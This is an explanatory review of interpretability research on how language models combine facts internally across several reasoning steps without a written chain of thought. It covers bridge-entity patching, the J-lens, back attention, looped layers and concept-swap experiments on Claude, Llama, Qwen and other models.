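A model may also represent more than one bridge at once. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of asking for the first letter of a banana's colour. The middle layers might represent yellow, brown and green together, and later layers might turn these into "y", "b" and "g", with the strongest colour giving the strongest letter.

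They tested this on 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born, such as the country's capital or calling code. Using the logit lens, they recorded scores for 117 countries in a middle layer and scores for the possible answers in the final layer. They then fitted one matrix $Q$ for each type of question:

$$\text{answer scores} \approx Q \times \text{country scores}$$

The matrix depends on what the question asks about the country but not on the celebrity. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, it explained on average more than half of the variation in the answer scores. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, it explained 86%.

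The same matrices still explained over 30% of the variation on average for invented people. A model can't have memorised the birthplace of someone who doesn't exist, so it can't be using a stored link between that person and an answer. However, a name that sounds Italian could suggest "Italy" and "Rome" independently. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they show a correlation and don't test whether the country scores cause the answer scores. If the country scores do cause the answer scores, a search for one bridge entity would miss part of the computation, because the model also uses countries that scored below the top one.

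### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models resolve the facts in order. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer often became readable at the last position in an earlier layer than the first bridge did at the subject:

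| Steps in the question | First bridge, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The percentages cover only questions where both could be read. For two-step questions, the average order still matches what Biran and colleagues found, but more than a third of individual questions reverse it.

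An answer readable at layer 4 may be a coincidence, though. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes often produces common countries and cities when it has little information to decode, and these are also common answers. They tried two filters that remove the 90% of outputs least related to the question. On four-step questions, one filter shrank the answer's lead over the bridge from 1.4 layers to 0.2, and the other shrank it to 0.8. GPT-J's averages show no such lead even without a filter, since the first bridge in a four-step question appears at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5. There is reasonable evidence that some questions don't follow a strict order, but how far the answer precedes the bridge is uncertain.

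Their explanation extends the recall and extraction that Geva and colleagues described for single facts. The early recall can already include possible final answers, from which later attention layers extract the one that fits. Liu and colleagues describe the probability of the answer $e_n$ as a sum over paths:

$$P(e_n) \approx w_{\text{step}} \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_i) \;+\; w_{\text{direct}}\, P_{\text{direct}}(e_n) \;+\; \dots$$

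Here $e_0$ is the subject, $e_1$ is the first bridge, and $r_i$ is the relation in step $i$. The weights $w$ measure how much the model relies on each path.

A made-up example shows why the direct path could matter more for longer questions. If the step-by-step path has weight 0.7 and succeeds at each step with probability 0.8, it contributes $0.7 \times 0.8^2 = 0.45$ for two steps but only $0.7 \times 0.8^4 = 0.29$ for four. A direct path with weight 0.3 that succeeds half the time contributes 0.15 in both cases, so its share of the total rises from 25% to 34%. Liu and colleagues do not measure these weights, which makes the formula hard to refute, because a strong enough direct path can explain almost any order of appearance.

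### Why the corrupted vector goes into the clean run

To test whether early recall at the last position affects the answer, Liu and colleagues needed an intervention that leaves the step-by-step path intact. Causal tracing does not do this, because it restores clean vectors in a run with a noisy subject, where that path has already failed. The model may then rely more on other cues, such as the words of the question, which would change the weights in the formula. Causal tracing would therefore measure a restored vector's effect in that unusual state.

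They therefore did the reverse and put one vector at a time from the noisy run into an otherwise clean run, so that the model keeps its normal balance between the paths. The effect of the vector at position $i$ and layer $l$ is the drop in the probability of the right answer:

$$\mathrm{IE}(i,l) = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patched}}^{(i,l)}$$

In GPT-J, corrupting early vectors at the last few positions did more damage than corrupting those at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, corrupting the last few positions did much less damage than corrupting the subject. Since the noise was added only to the subject, an early vector at the last position can differ between the two runs only through information that attention has already moved from the subject. The GPT-J result suggests that some information about the subject reaches the last positions early and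 affects the answer. This information could be a guess at the final answer, as Liu and colleagues propose, or just the subject's identity, which later layers process step by step.

The weak effect in Llama 3 8B is also ambiguous, because this test can underestimate a direct path that the step-by-step path backs up.

Liu and colleagues also reinterpret the earlier evidence. In their account, knockout weakens the early recall of possible answers at the last position, and back-patching strengthens it. Both results fit their account and the bridge-first account equally well.

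### Replacing the bridge

The accounts' predictions differ most clearly when a researcher changes only the bridge. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related prediction in an eight-layer transformer trained on made-up facts. If the model uses a bridge, it should accept the same entity's vector from a different fact. For example, a vector for Lennon from a prompt about his birthplace's most famous musician should work in the question about "Imagine".

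Early in training, the model answered almost all the two-hop questions it had been trained on, but the swap usually led to a wrong answer. The model had apparently memorised the answers. Later, the swap began to work at about the time the model started to answer new combinations of facts. Two models can therefore give the same correct answers while only one uses a general representation of the bridge.

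Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, replaced the bridge with a different entity in three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For a question about the head of state of a person's country, for example, Shi recorded the model's vector for "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and put it at the end of the description of the country. On 213 questions, the models then gave the answer that fits the new entity 57–68% of the time, compared with 43–51% correct answers to the original questions.

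This is strong evidence that later layers can read an entity from that position and look up a fact about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they keep doing this until late in the network. Cutting attention to the description from layer 24 of 28 onwards left at least 90% of the correct answers intact, while starting the cut at any earlier layer left fewer. But replacing the whole vector also removes information about the original person, which a shortcut would need, so the model might use an inserted bridge even on questions where it would normally take the shortcut.

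A narrower swap avoids much of this problem. *MicroLens* (2026) used the J-lens, which reads vectors by their average effect on later words, to study Gemma-3-4B on prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At "Dallas", it exchanged only the direction for Texas with the direction for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A direct link from Dallas to Austin should have survived this change, because the rest of the vector still represented Dallas. This is one selected example with an amplified edit. (Anthropic has made similar swaps in its Claude models.)

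A successful swap rules out a pure shortcut for that question, but a direct path may still contribute. The probability of the old answer after the swap would help show whether it does. "Austin" should lose nearly all its advantage over other capitals if the model worked only through Texas, but keep some of it if a direct path also contributed, even when "Sacramento" is the most likely answer. Running this test separately on questions that do and don't pass the shortcut filters would also show whether the filters separate two mechanisms or only the extremes of a mixture.

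## Why do internal chains of steps break off?

A model may correctly answer who performed "Imagine" and who John Lennon's spouse was, yet fail to name the spouse of the song's performer unless it writes out the intermediate step. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought. To measure what a model can do internally, they have it answer without them.

### How far models get without writing

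Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions in this way. In October 2026, Detkov, Karish and colleagues tested 15 open models in *ImplicitHop* on chains of up to six Wikidata facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" For facts held in memory, they counted a question only if the model could recall every fact in the chain. The table covers three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families.

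| Where the model can find the facts | Two steps | Four steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in its memory | 37–64% | at most 12% | 2–6% |
| Only in the prompt, under invented names | 100% | 81% (Kimi) | 4–29% |
| In both | – | – | 36–71% |

Long chains fail more often than a constant error rate would suggest. A two-step question requires one join between facts, and a four-step question requires three. The best model on two-step questions answered 64% of them from memory. If it made every join at that rate, it would answer $0.64^3$, or 26%, of the four-step questions. None of the three models got more than 12% right, so later joins are probably harder than the first.

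The newest closed models complete longer chains. In a small informal test without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. It was right in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was. When the question also replaced the Danube with the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. These figures measure how reliably Astra completes one particular chain, not how well it answers such questions in general.

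Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) uses a broader measure: how long people take to answer questions that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. This was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The measure covers 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding, so it can't be converted into a number of steps.

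Whether a model completes the chain also depends on the kind of intermediate answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) leaves out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training data. On the remaining questions, the best models could combine the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

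Putting the facts in the prompt helps a lot in the table above, but not in every task. Detkov and colleagues also listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes in the prompt and asked for a node exactly two or three connections away from a given one. The three large models were right 9–40% of the time for two connections and 12–24% for three. By a rough calculation, choosing a node at random would be right about 15% of the time for two connections and 25% for three. This task is harder than following a chain of facts because each node has several neighbours and the model must exclude nodes reachable by a shorter route.

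Small models can fail even on simple chains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens. The test prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, most models scored little above the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had been trained only to predict text, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in that training.

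### Combining newly learned facts

For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 such pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

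The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but otherwise they did no better than chance on the 243 pairs. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the right city no higher probability than a city from another question.

Storing facts in the wrong order could break some chains, but it can't explain a complete failure. If the layers that recall Russ's spouse come after those that recall Hay's birthplace, the model identifies Hay too late to use the second fact. But if models stored facts at random depths, about half of the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts only in layers 0 to 12 and the second only in layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed at chance. They then rewarded the model for representing the bridge in layer 10, which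 it learned to do on the training questions but not on new ones.

The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The shared-document result is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning, because the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing when they appear together.

Tests that combine new and old knowledge give clearer evidence. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on new facts, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. Because the people are invented, the model can't have memorised the answers. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out the intermediate steps. It recalled over 99% of the new facts but only about 65% of the old ones, so perfect combination would have given a score of about 65%, and the model achieved roughly 30% of that.

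Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents Hay differently when he is the answer to a question than when he is its subject. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" produces a vector suited to outputting the word "Hay", which may not work as the starting point for another lookup. They were surprised that the models could still combine a new fact with an old one.

### Why upper layers may not learn the second lookup

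An August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues offers an explanation that also fits this mixed result. They trained their eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 made-up entities and on many two-step questions, but left 5% of the facts out of those questions. The model later answered new two-step questions with over 80% accuracy when one of these facts was the first step, but failed almost completely when one was the second step, even though it could recall the same fact on its own.

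Suppose the model learns who Lennon's spouse is from a single-fact question. Lennon's name is in the prompt, so the early layers can look up Ono, and the upper layers only have to turn her representation into an output word. In the question about "Imagine", the early layers are needed to find Lennon, so the upper layers have to look up Ono. They have learned to do this only for facts that were the second step of a training question.

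Zhang and colleagues checked this by blocking attention in windows of three layers:

| Type of question | Blocked hop | Window in the lower layers | Window covering layers 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | From the entity to its relation | Accuracy falls sharply | Little effect |
| Two steps | From the first relation, where the bridge forms, to the second | Almost no effect | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

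The model therefore looks up a fact early when the prompt names the entity, but late when it has to infer the entity first. In another test, the researchers trained layers 6 to 8 on the withheld facts, presenting them as internal vectors instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on questions where such a fact was the second step, even though the extra training included no two-step questions about these facts. The result supports the explanation more strongly than the knockout alone, because the training added the skill that the model was thought to lack.

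In the mixed test by Balesni and colleagues, the new fact always came first. The second fact came from pretraining, where the model may have learned to use it as a second step. If this explanation is right, the model would usually fail when an old fact came first and a new one second. The explanation might also account for the gap between countries and years, since ordinary text more often requires facts about an implied country than about an implied year. Neither claim follows directly from the experiments, which used a small model trained on a very regular set of facts.

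### Back attention

Even if the upper layers can do the second lookup, they may start it too late. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", which should continue with "Leopold". The model can identify Mozart's mother (Maria) only at the word "mother" or later, because that word comes after the composer's name.

Llama 2 7B scored three candidates for each of 568 questions in which all the entities were people. It gave the highest score to the right person in 52.3% of cases, to the bridge (here Maria) in 42.4%, and to the first person's own spouse (here Constanze) in 5.3%.

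In Yu and colleagues' account of how a model recalls a single fact, MLPs and attention first gather information about the entity, as in Geva and colleagues' account. Yu and colleagues add two later stages at the relation and last positions. MLPs there combine this information with the relation, and then attention and MLPs extract the specific answer.

The wrong answers seem to arise in this last stage. Around layer 28 of 32, attention moves information about Maria from "mother" to the last position. This directly raises Maria's score and leaves only the last few layers to look up her spouse. Leopold's score also rises, but by less. This explanation is based on tracing which neurons contribute to right and wrong answers, and activation patching showed a similar trend.

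Back attention gives an early layer access to this late information. The model first runs normally and keeps the vectors from every layer. The chosen early layer then computes

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_{\text{low}}W_Q)(h_{\text{high}}W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) h_{\text{high}}W_V W_O$$

where $h_{\text{low}}$ is the layer's own input and $h_{\text{high}}$ contains the outputs of that layer and the layers above it. The model adds $B$ to the early layer's input and runs again. Back-patching also reuses late vectors, but back attention learns which ones to bring back instead of leaving the choice to the researcher.

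Yu and colleagues inserted back attention into layer 6 of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned it. On two-step questions, accuracy rose from 6.5–11.5% to 37.0–47.8%. On a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama 3 8B improved from 21.1% to 88.9%. For the Mozart prompt, layer 6 at the last position attended mainly to vectors from layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as intended.

Some of these gains may come from the extra training, since the comparison is with the original models and not with models fine-tuned on the same questions in another way. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by training every model from scratch on addition. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8%, a two-layer one 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. The model with back attention has 56.7% as many parameters as the two-layer model but runs its single layer twice.

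### Longer chains need more data and more layers

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models saw every single fact and some of the combined questions, and the test used other combinations. With 500 people and 20 relations, the smallest amounts of data that gave over 80% accuracy were:

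| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The researchers tried only one dataset size for two steps, so fewer questions might have been enough. For four steps, even a million questions gave only 6.3% accuracy. Each extra step multiplied the required data by ten, although the model needed a smaller share of the possible questions.

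The growth comes mainly from the number of ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 four-step questions were enough. A model that first learned two-step questions, then three-step ones, also needed fewer four-step questions, only 100,000. The researchers found that it builds on the lookups it learned earlier. Mixing easy and hard questions from the start helped much less, so the order of training matters, not just the extra data.

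Patching showed that the four-step model finds the bridges one after another at the last position. Changing the first bridge had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones mattered in deeper layers. A method that uses separate layers for each step needs more layers as the chain grows.

Yao and colleagues also prove that some sets of relations require this growth, assuming that the attention weights don't depend on which person the question is about. The relations come before the person's name in their questions, so the vectors at those tokens contain nothing about the person. Attention can pass on only a limited amount of information from them in each layer. In total, it must be enough to specify what the whole chain of relations does to any person, and for some sets of relations that amount grows with the number of steps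 $k$. The resulting bound on the number of layers is

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per vector entry, $d$ the length of the vectors and $H$ the number of heads. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is $8 \times 16 \times 768 \times 12$, or about 1.2 million. The theorem therefore guarantees linear growth, but it requires only one layer per 1.2 million steps. It doesn't explain why models already struggle with four. The experiments are better evidence for that.

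### Combining facts in parallel

A model can do more than one step per layer if the facts are in the prompt. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculate how far information could travel if every position attended to every earlier position that shares an item with it. Take a prompt that lists parents and children as "Ben Jack, Jack Luke, Luke Noah" and ends with "Ben". The table shows which names each position holds:

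| After layer | First "Jack" | "Luke" in the second pair | "Noah" | Final "Ben" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben, Jack | Jack, Luke | Luke, Noah | Ben |
| 2 | Ben, Jack | Ben, Jack, Luke | Jack, Luke, Noah | Ben, Jack |
| 3 | Ben, Jack | Ben, Jack, Luke | Ben, Jack, Luke, Noah | Ben, Jack, Luke, Noah |

In layer 2, the position of "Noah" joins the second and third pairs while the final "Ben" retrieves Jack. In layer 3, the final position can then go directly from Jack to Noah. This completes three steps in three layers, whereas a model that follows the chain one link at a time completes only two because it needs the first layer to form the pairs. The joined stretches can double in length at each layer, so the advantage grows quickly.

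Some orderings allow even more. If a pair comes after both of its neighbours in the chain, its position can take in both at once, and the stretches can triple. For a model with $L$ attention layers, the maximum number of steps $S$ is

$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

Three layers allow 3 to 4 steps, and six allow 31 to 121. The lower limit holds for any order of the facts, and the upper limit for the most favourable order.

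Tian and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to test this. It solved three-step problems perfectly. On four-step problems it scored about 90% when the third fact came after the second and fourth, as the theory requires, and about 20% otherwise. On five-step problems, which it should not be able to solve, it scored 25.1%.

By the same formula, a 32-layer model could take more than two billion steps, so the number of layers alone can't explain failures at four or six steps. The formula assumes that vectors are large enough to keep all the collected items separate and that attention finds every match. Training may not produce such weights. Tian and colleagues mostly tested three-layer models because deeper ones were hard to train on the longer chains, and Guo and colleagues' three-layer model learned to follow one link at a time.

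Parallel combination is also harder when the facts are in memory. If the prompt contains "Luke Noah", the model can join this pair to others before it has identified Luke as the person the question leads to. To recall Luke's child, the model normally has to identify Luke first. Otherwise, it would have to compute in advance where a combination of relations leads from every possible person. This may be one reason the models in *ImplicitHop* did so much better with facts in the prompt.

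### Reusing layers in a loop

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest computation that a network can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and calculate upper limits for the Gemma 3 models. Running the same layers repeatedly can extend this computation without adding parameters. If a three-layer model runs twice, we can put $L = 6$ into the formula above, which raises the range from 3–4 steps to 31–121. A model that follows one link per layer would go only from two steps to five. Both counts assume that the same weights can do what each pass requires. (Models trained to reason in continuous vectors gain extra passes in a related way.)

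A loop also lets the model reuse stored facts. Zhang and colleagues tested this benefit without adding depth. Their looped model still had eight layers, but the top four shared their weights with the bottom four, so the upper layers could use whatever the lower layers had learned about looking up a fact. "Withheld" in the table means that the fact did not appear in any two-step training question.

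| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Withheld | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Withheld | almost 0% | 97% |
| Withheld | Withheld | almost 0% | 84% |

The bridge's vector also became much more similar to the vector the same entity has when the prompt names it. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, rose from about 0 to 0.81. This supports the idea that the upper layers can now treat an inferred entity like a named one. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, looped models scored 74–79% when only the second fact was withheld and 62–66% when both were.

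Models that share weights across layers still need depth. A looped model with only four layers reached about 10% when both facts were withheld, and deeper ones did better. GPT-6 Astra also reuses layers, which may help explain its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on long chains, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the loop.

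## Does the model reason with the combined representation?

If a model answers the spider prompt by first identifying the spider, replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of another animal should change the number of legs in the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports this experiment on Claude models. To avoid changing the rest of each vector, the researchers needed a direction in the residual stream that represents "spider" alone. They developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find such directions.

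### What the J-lens measures

Suppose we slightly change the vector at "webs" in a middle layer. The change passes through the later layers and, through attention, reaches later positions, so the final vectors at "webs" and "is" change a little too. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in one vector into the resulting change in another. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 text samples, over all source positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

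$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix for each layer $\ell$. To read a vector as words, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own output layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Vectors are columns, $W_U$ is the output matrix and "norm" is the final normalisation step. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing, so it works only if a middle layer represents words in the same directions as the final layer. Suppose the output layer takes the score for "spider" from the second entry of a two-entry vector, but a middle layer stores "spider" in the first entry, as (3, 0). The logit lens then gives "spider" a score of 0. If the later layers on average swap the two entries, multiplying by $J_\ell$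 gives (0, 3), and the J-lens score is 3.

The average matters because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes a direction's general effect with how the model uses it in that prompt. The J-lens vector for "spider", one row of $W_U J_\ell$, is a direction that makes the word more likely across many contexts, either immediately or later in the text.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the reviewers Anthropic invited, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later positions (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). After "Michael Jordan", the next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but the model has already retrieved the sport and may use it several words later. The J-lens can detect this because its derivative covers later positions.

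A two-step question that leads through Mars to the answer "red" shows the difference. In successive layers, the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below 58% of the network's depth (layer 58 in the researchers' numbering, which runs from 0 to 100). The researchers also tried the tuned lens, which uses a linear map trained to predict the model's output. It gave "red" from 38% of depth onwards but mostly missed Mars, so a lens can predict the output well and still be bad at revealing the steps before it.

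The J-lens has more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so a combination of enough of them can reproduce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to vectors that can be made by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a vector is the combination of this kind that is closest to it. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream.

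### Exchanging the spider for an ant

In the middle layers, the J-lens reads "spider" from the spider prompt. To test whether the answer depends on it, the researchers exchange the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in each vector $h$. Let the two columns of $V$ be the J-lens vectors for these words. The coordinate swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amount of each J-lens vector in $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If $h$ contains 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap removes 3.5 units of "spider" and adds 3.5 units of "ant". Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

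Making this swap at every position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". As in the Dallas example, this is evidence against the model relying only on a shortcut, in this case from "spins webs" directly to "8", though the shortcut may still contribute.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step prompts, each time replacing the true intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top answer became the one that fits the replacement. The swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

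A swap can also change words the model writes before the concept. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model's second line ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The swap can't have worked only by making the model say "light", because the word before it also changed to fit the new rhyme.

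The 30% failure rate on the larger models could mean that the model sometimes reaches the answer by another route, or that the J-lens vector captures too little of the concept. A second experiment somewhat supports the latter explanation. The researchers used prompts that name a country, month, animal or number and ask for different facts about it. Exchanging "France" for "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present before the swap.

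### Could the swap carry the answer with it?

The J-lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", since the two often occur together. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then directly remove some "8" and add some "6", without the model looking anything up.

To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer itself in different ranges of layers and compared the effects. If swapping the intermediate worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. This order would be expected if the model first used "spider" and then produced "8", because changing the animal has no effect on the answer once the model has looked up the number of legs, while changing the number still works.

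Nanda considered a related possibility, that the model might complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" without identifying France. It could add a general association with France to a general direction for capital cities, and the sum might point to "Paris". "France" and "Paris" would then share the same association, so swapping either should work about equally well. The difference in depth counts against this too, and Nanda accepts the evidence that Claude uses intermediate concepts.

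However, when Nanda and two students repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, they found some prompts on which the two swaps were about equally effective. The difference in depth is still good evidence about the typical prompt in Sonnet 4.5, but researchers have to check it again for each new model and, ideally, each prompt.

### How much of the concept affects the answer?

Most of what a model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space. To see whether this larger part also affects reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split each resulting representation into a part inside the J-space,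 which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a part outside it.

They then swapped one part at a time on 90 two-step prompts:

| What the researchers swapped | Prompts where the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors, as before | 60% |
| Only the J-space part of the separately built representation | 61% |
| Only the rest of that representation | 28% |
| Only the rest, while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values | 6% |

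The small J-space part therefore had more than twice the effect of the much larger remainder. Most of the remainder's effect also seems to pass through the J-space, since it nearly disappeared when the researchers held the J-space fixed. But doing so also preserves the original concept, which continues to support the original answer, so the 6% may understate what the remainder could do by itself.

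The network's weights partly explain this. When the researchers fed single directions into the next MLP, it amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. This test is only a rough guide, because an MLP normally receives a whole vector and its response depends on everything in it.

A concept can also be present without affecting how the model performs a task. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The J-lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all answers that required naming the language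 or reasoning from it, but had little effect on continuing the text or noticing a sentence in another language.

Removing J-space content in general also affected some tasks much more than others. At every position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly affected multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, which fits the idea that written steps replace some of the results it would otherwise have to hold internally.

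The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which explains conscious access in the brain as the broadcasting of selected information to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, asked whether concepts enter the J-space abruptly, as the theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]". In early layers, the model's vector changed gradually with the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the model's depth it was usually close to one country or the other. At least for an ambiguous name, the model tends to settle on one concept before it reasons further. This differs from the parallel bridges that Shalev and colleagues describe, though mixing two inputs is different from being uncertain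 about a fact.

### Intermediate results in arithmetic

Arithmetic is a stricter test because each intermediate result implies an exact answer. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at about 71% of the model's depth. The next result, 42, reached the top about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

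Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order with activation patching that didn't use J-lens vectors. To change an intermediate value, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts with some other value, subtracted the average for the true value, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer at about 71% of depth but not much earlier or later. Changing 42 did so at about 79%, and changing 49 only near the end. The J-lens thus shows each number at the depth where that number affects the answer.

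Coordinate swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show what the model does with each result:

| Original concept | Replacement | Answer the replacement implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Becomes the top answer |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the top answer |
| 7 | Another number | Depends on the number | More likely, but not the top answer |
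| 4 or 17 | Another number | Depends on the number | Almost none |

The first two rows are especially convincing because the same number, 63, leads to different answers depending on which result it replaces. It can't simply be pushing the model towards one fixed output, so later layers must apply the remaining operations to it.

The third row shows that the model doesn't always split the problem into the same parts as the written expression. It seems to merge "times" and "2" into a single doubling operation before applying it to 21.

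The J-lens shows the combined representation and what the model does with it, but the last row shows that it misses how the model combined the original numbers. The J-lens shows 21 only after the model has computed it, and swapping either of the original numbers has almost no effect, so the first addition apparently takes place outside the J-space. This addition is the step most like assembling "spider" from "animal", "spins" and "webs", since 21 is the first result that the model assembles from separate tokens.

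### Do the results hold in other models?

Nanda's team built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 text samples and reproduced some of the main findings. Nanda expects the method to miss concepts and produce false positives, partly because each vector belongs to a single token. For example, "photosynthesis" takes several tokens in Claude, so the J-lens showed only the fragment "phot".

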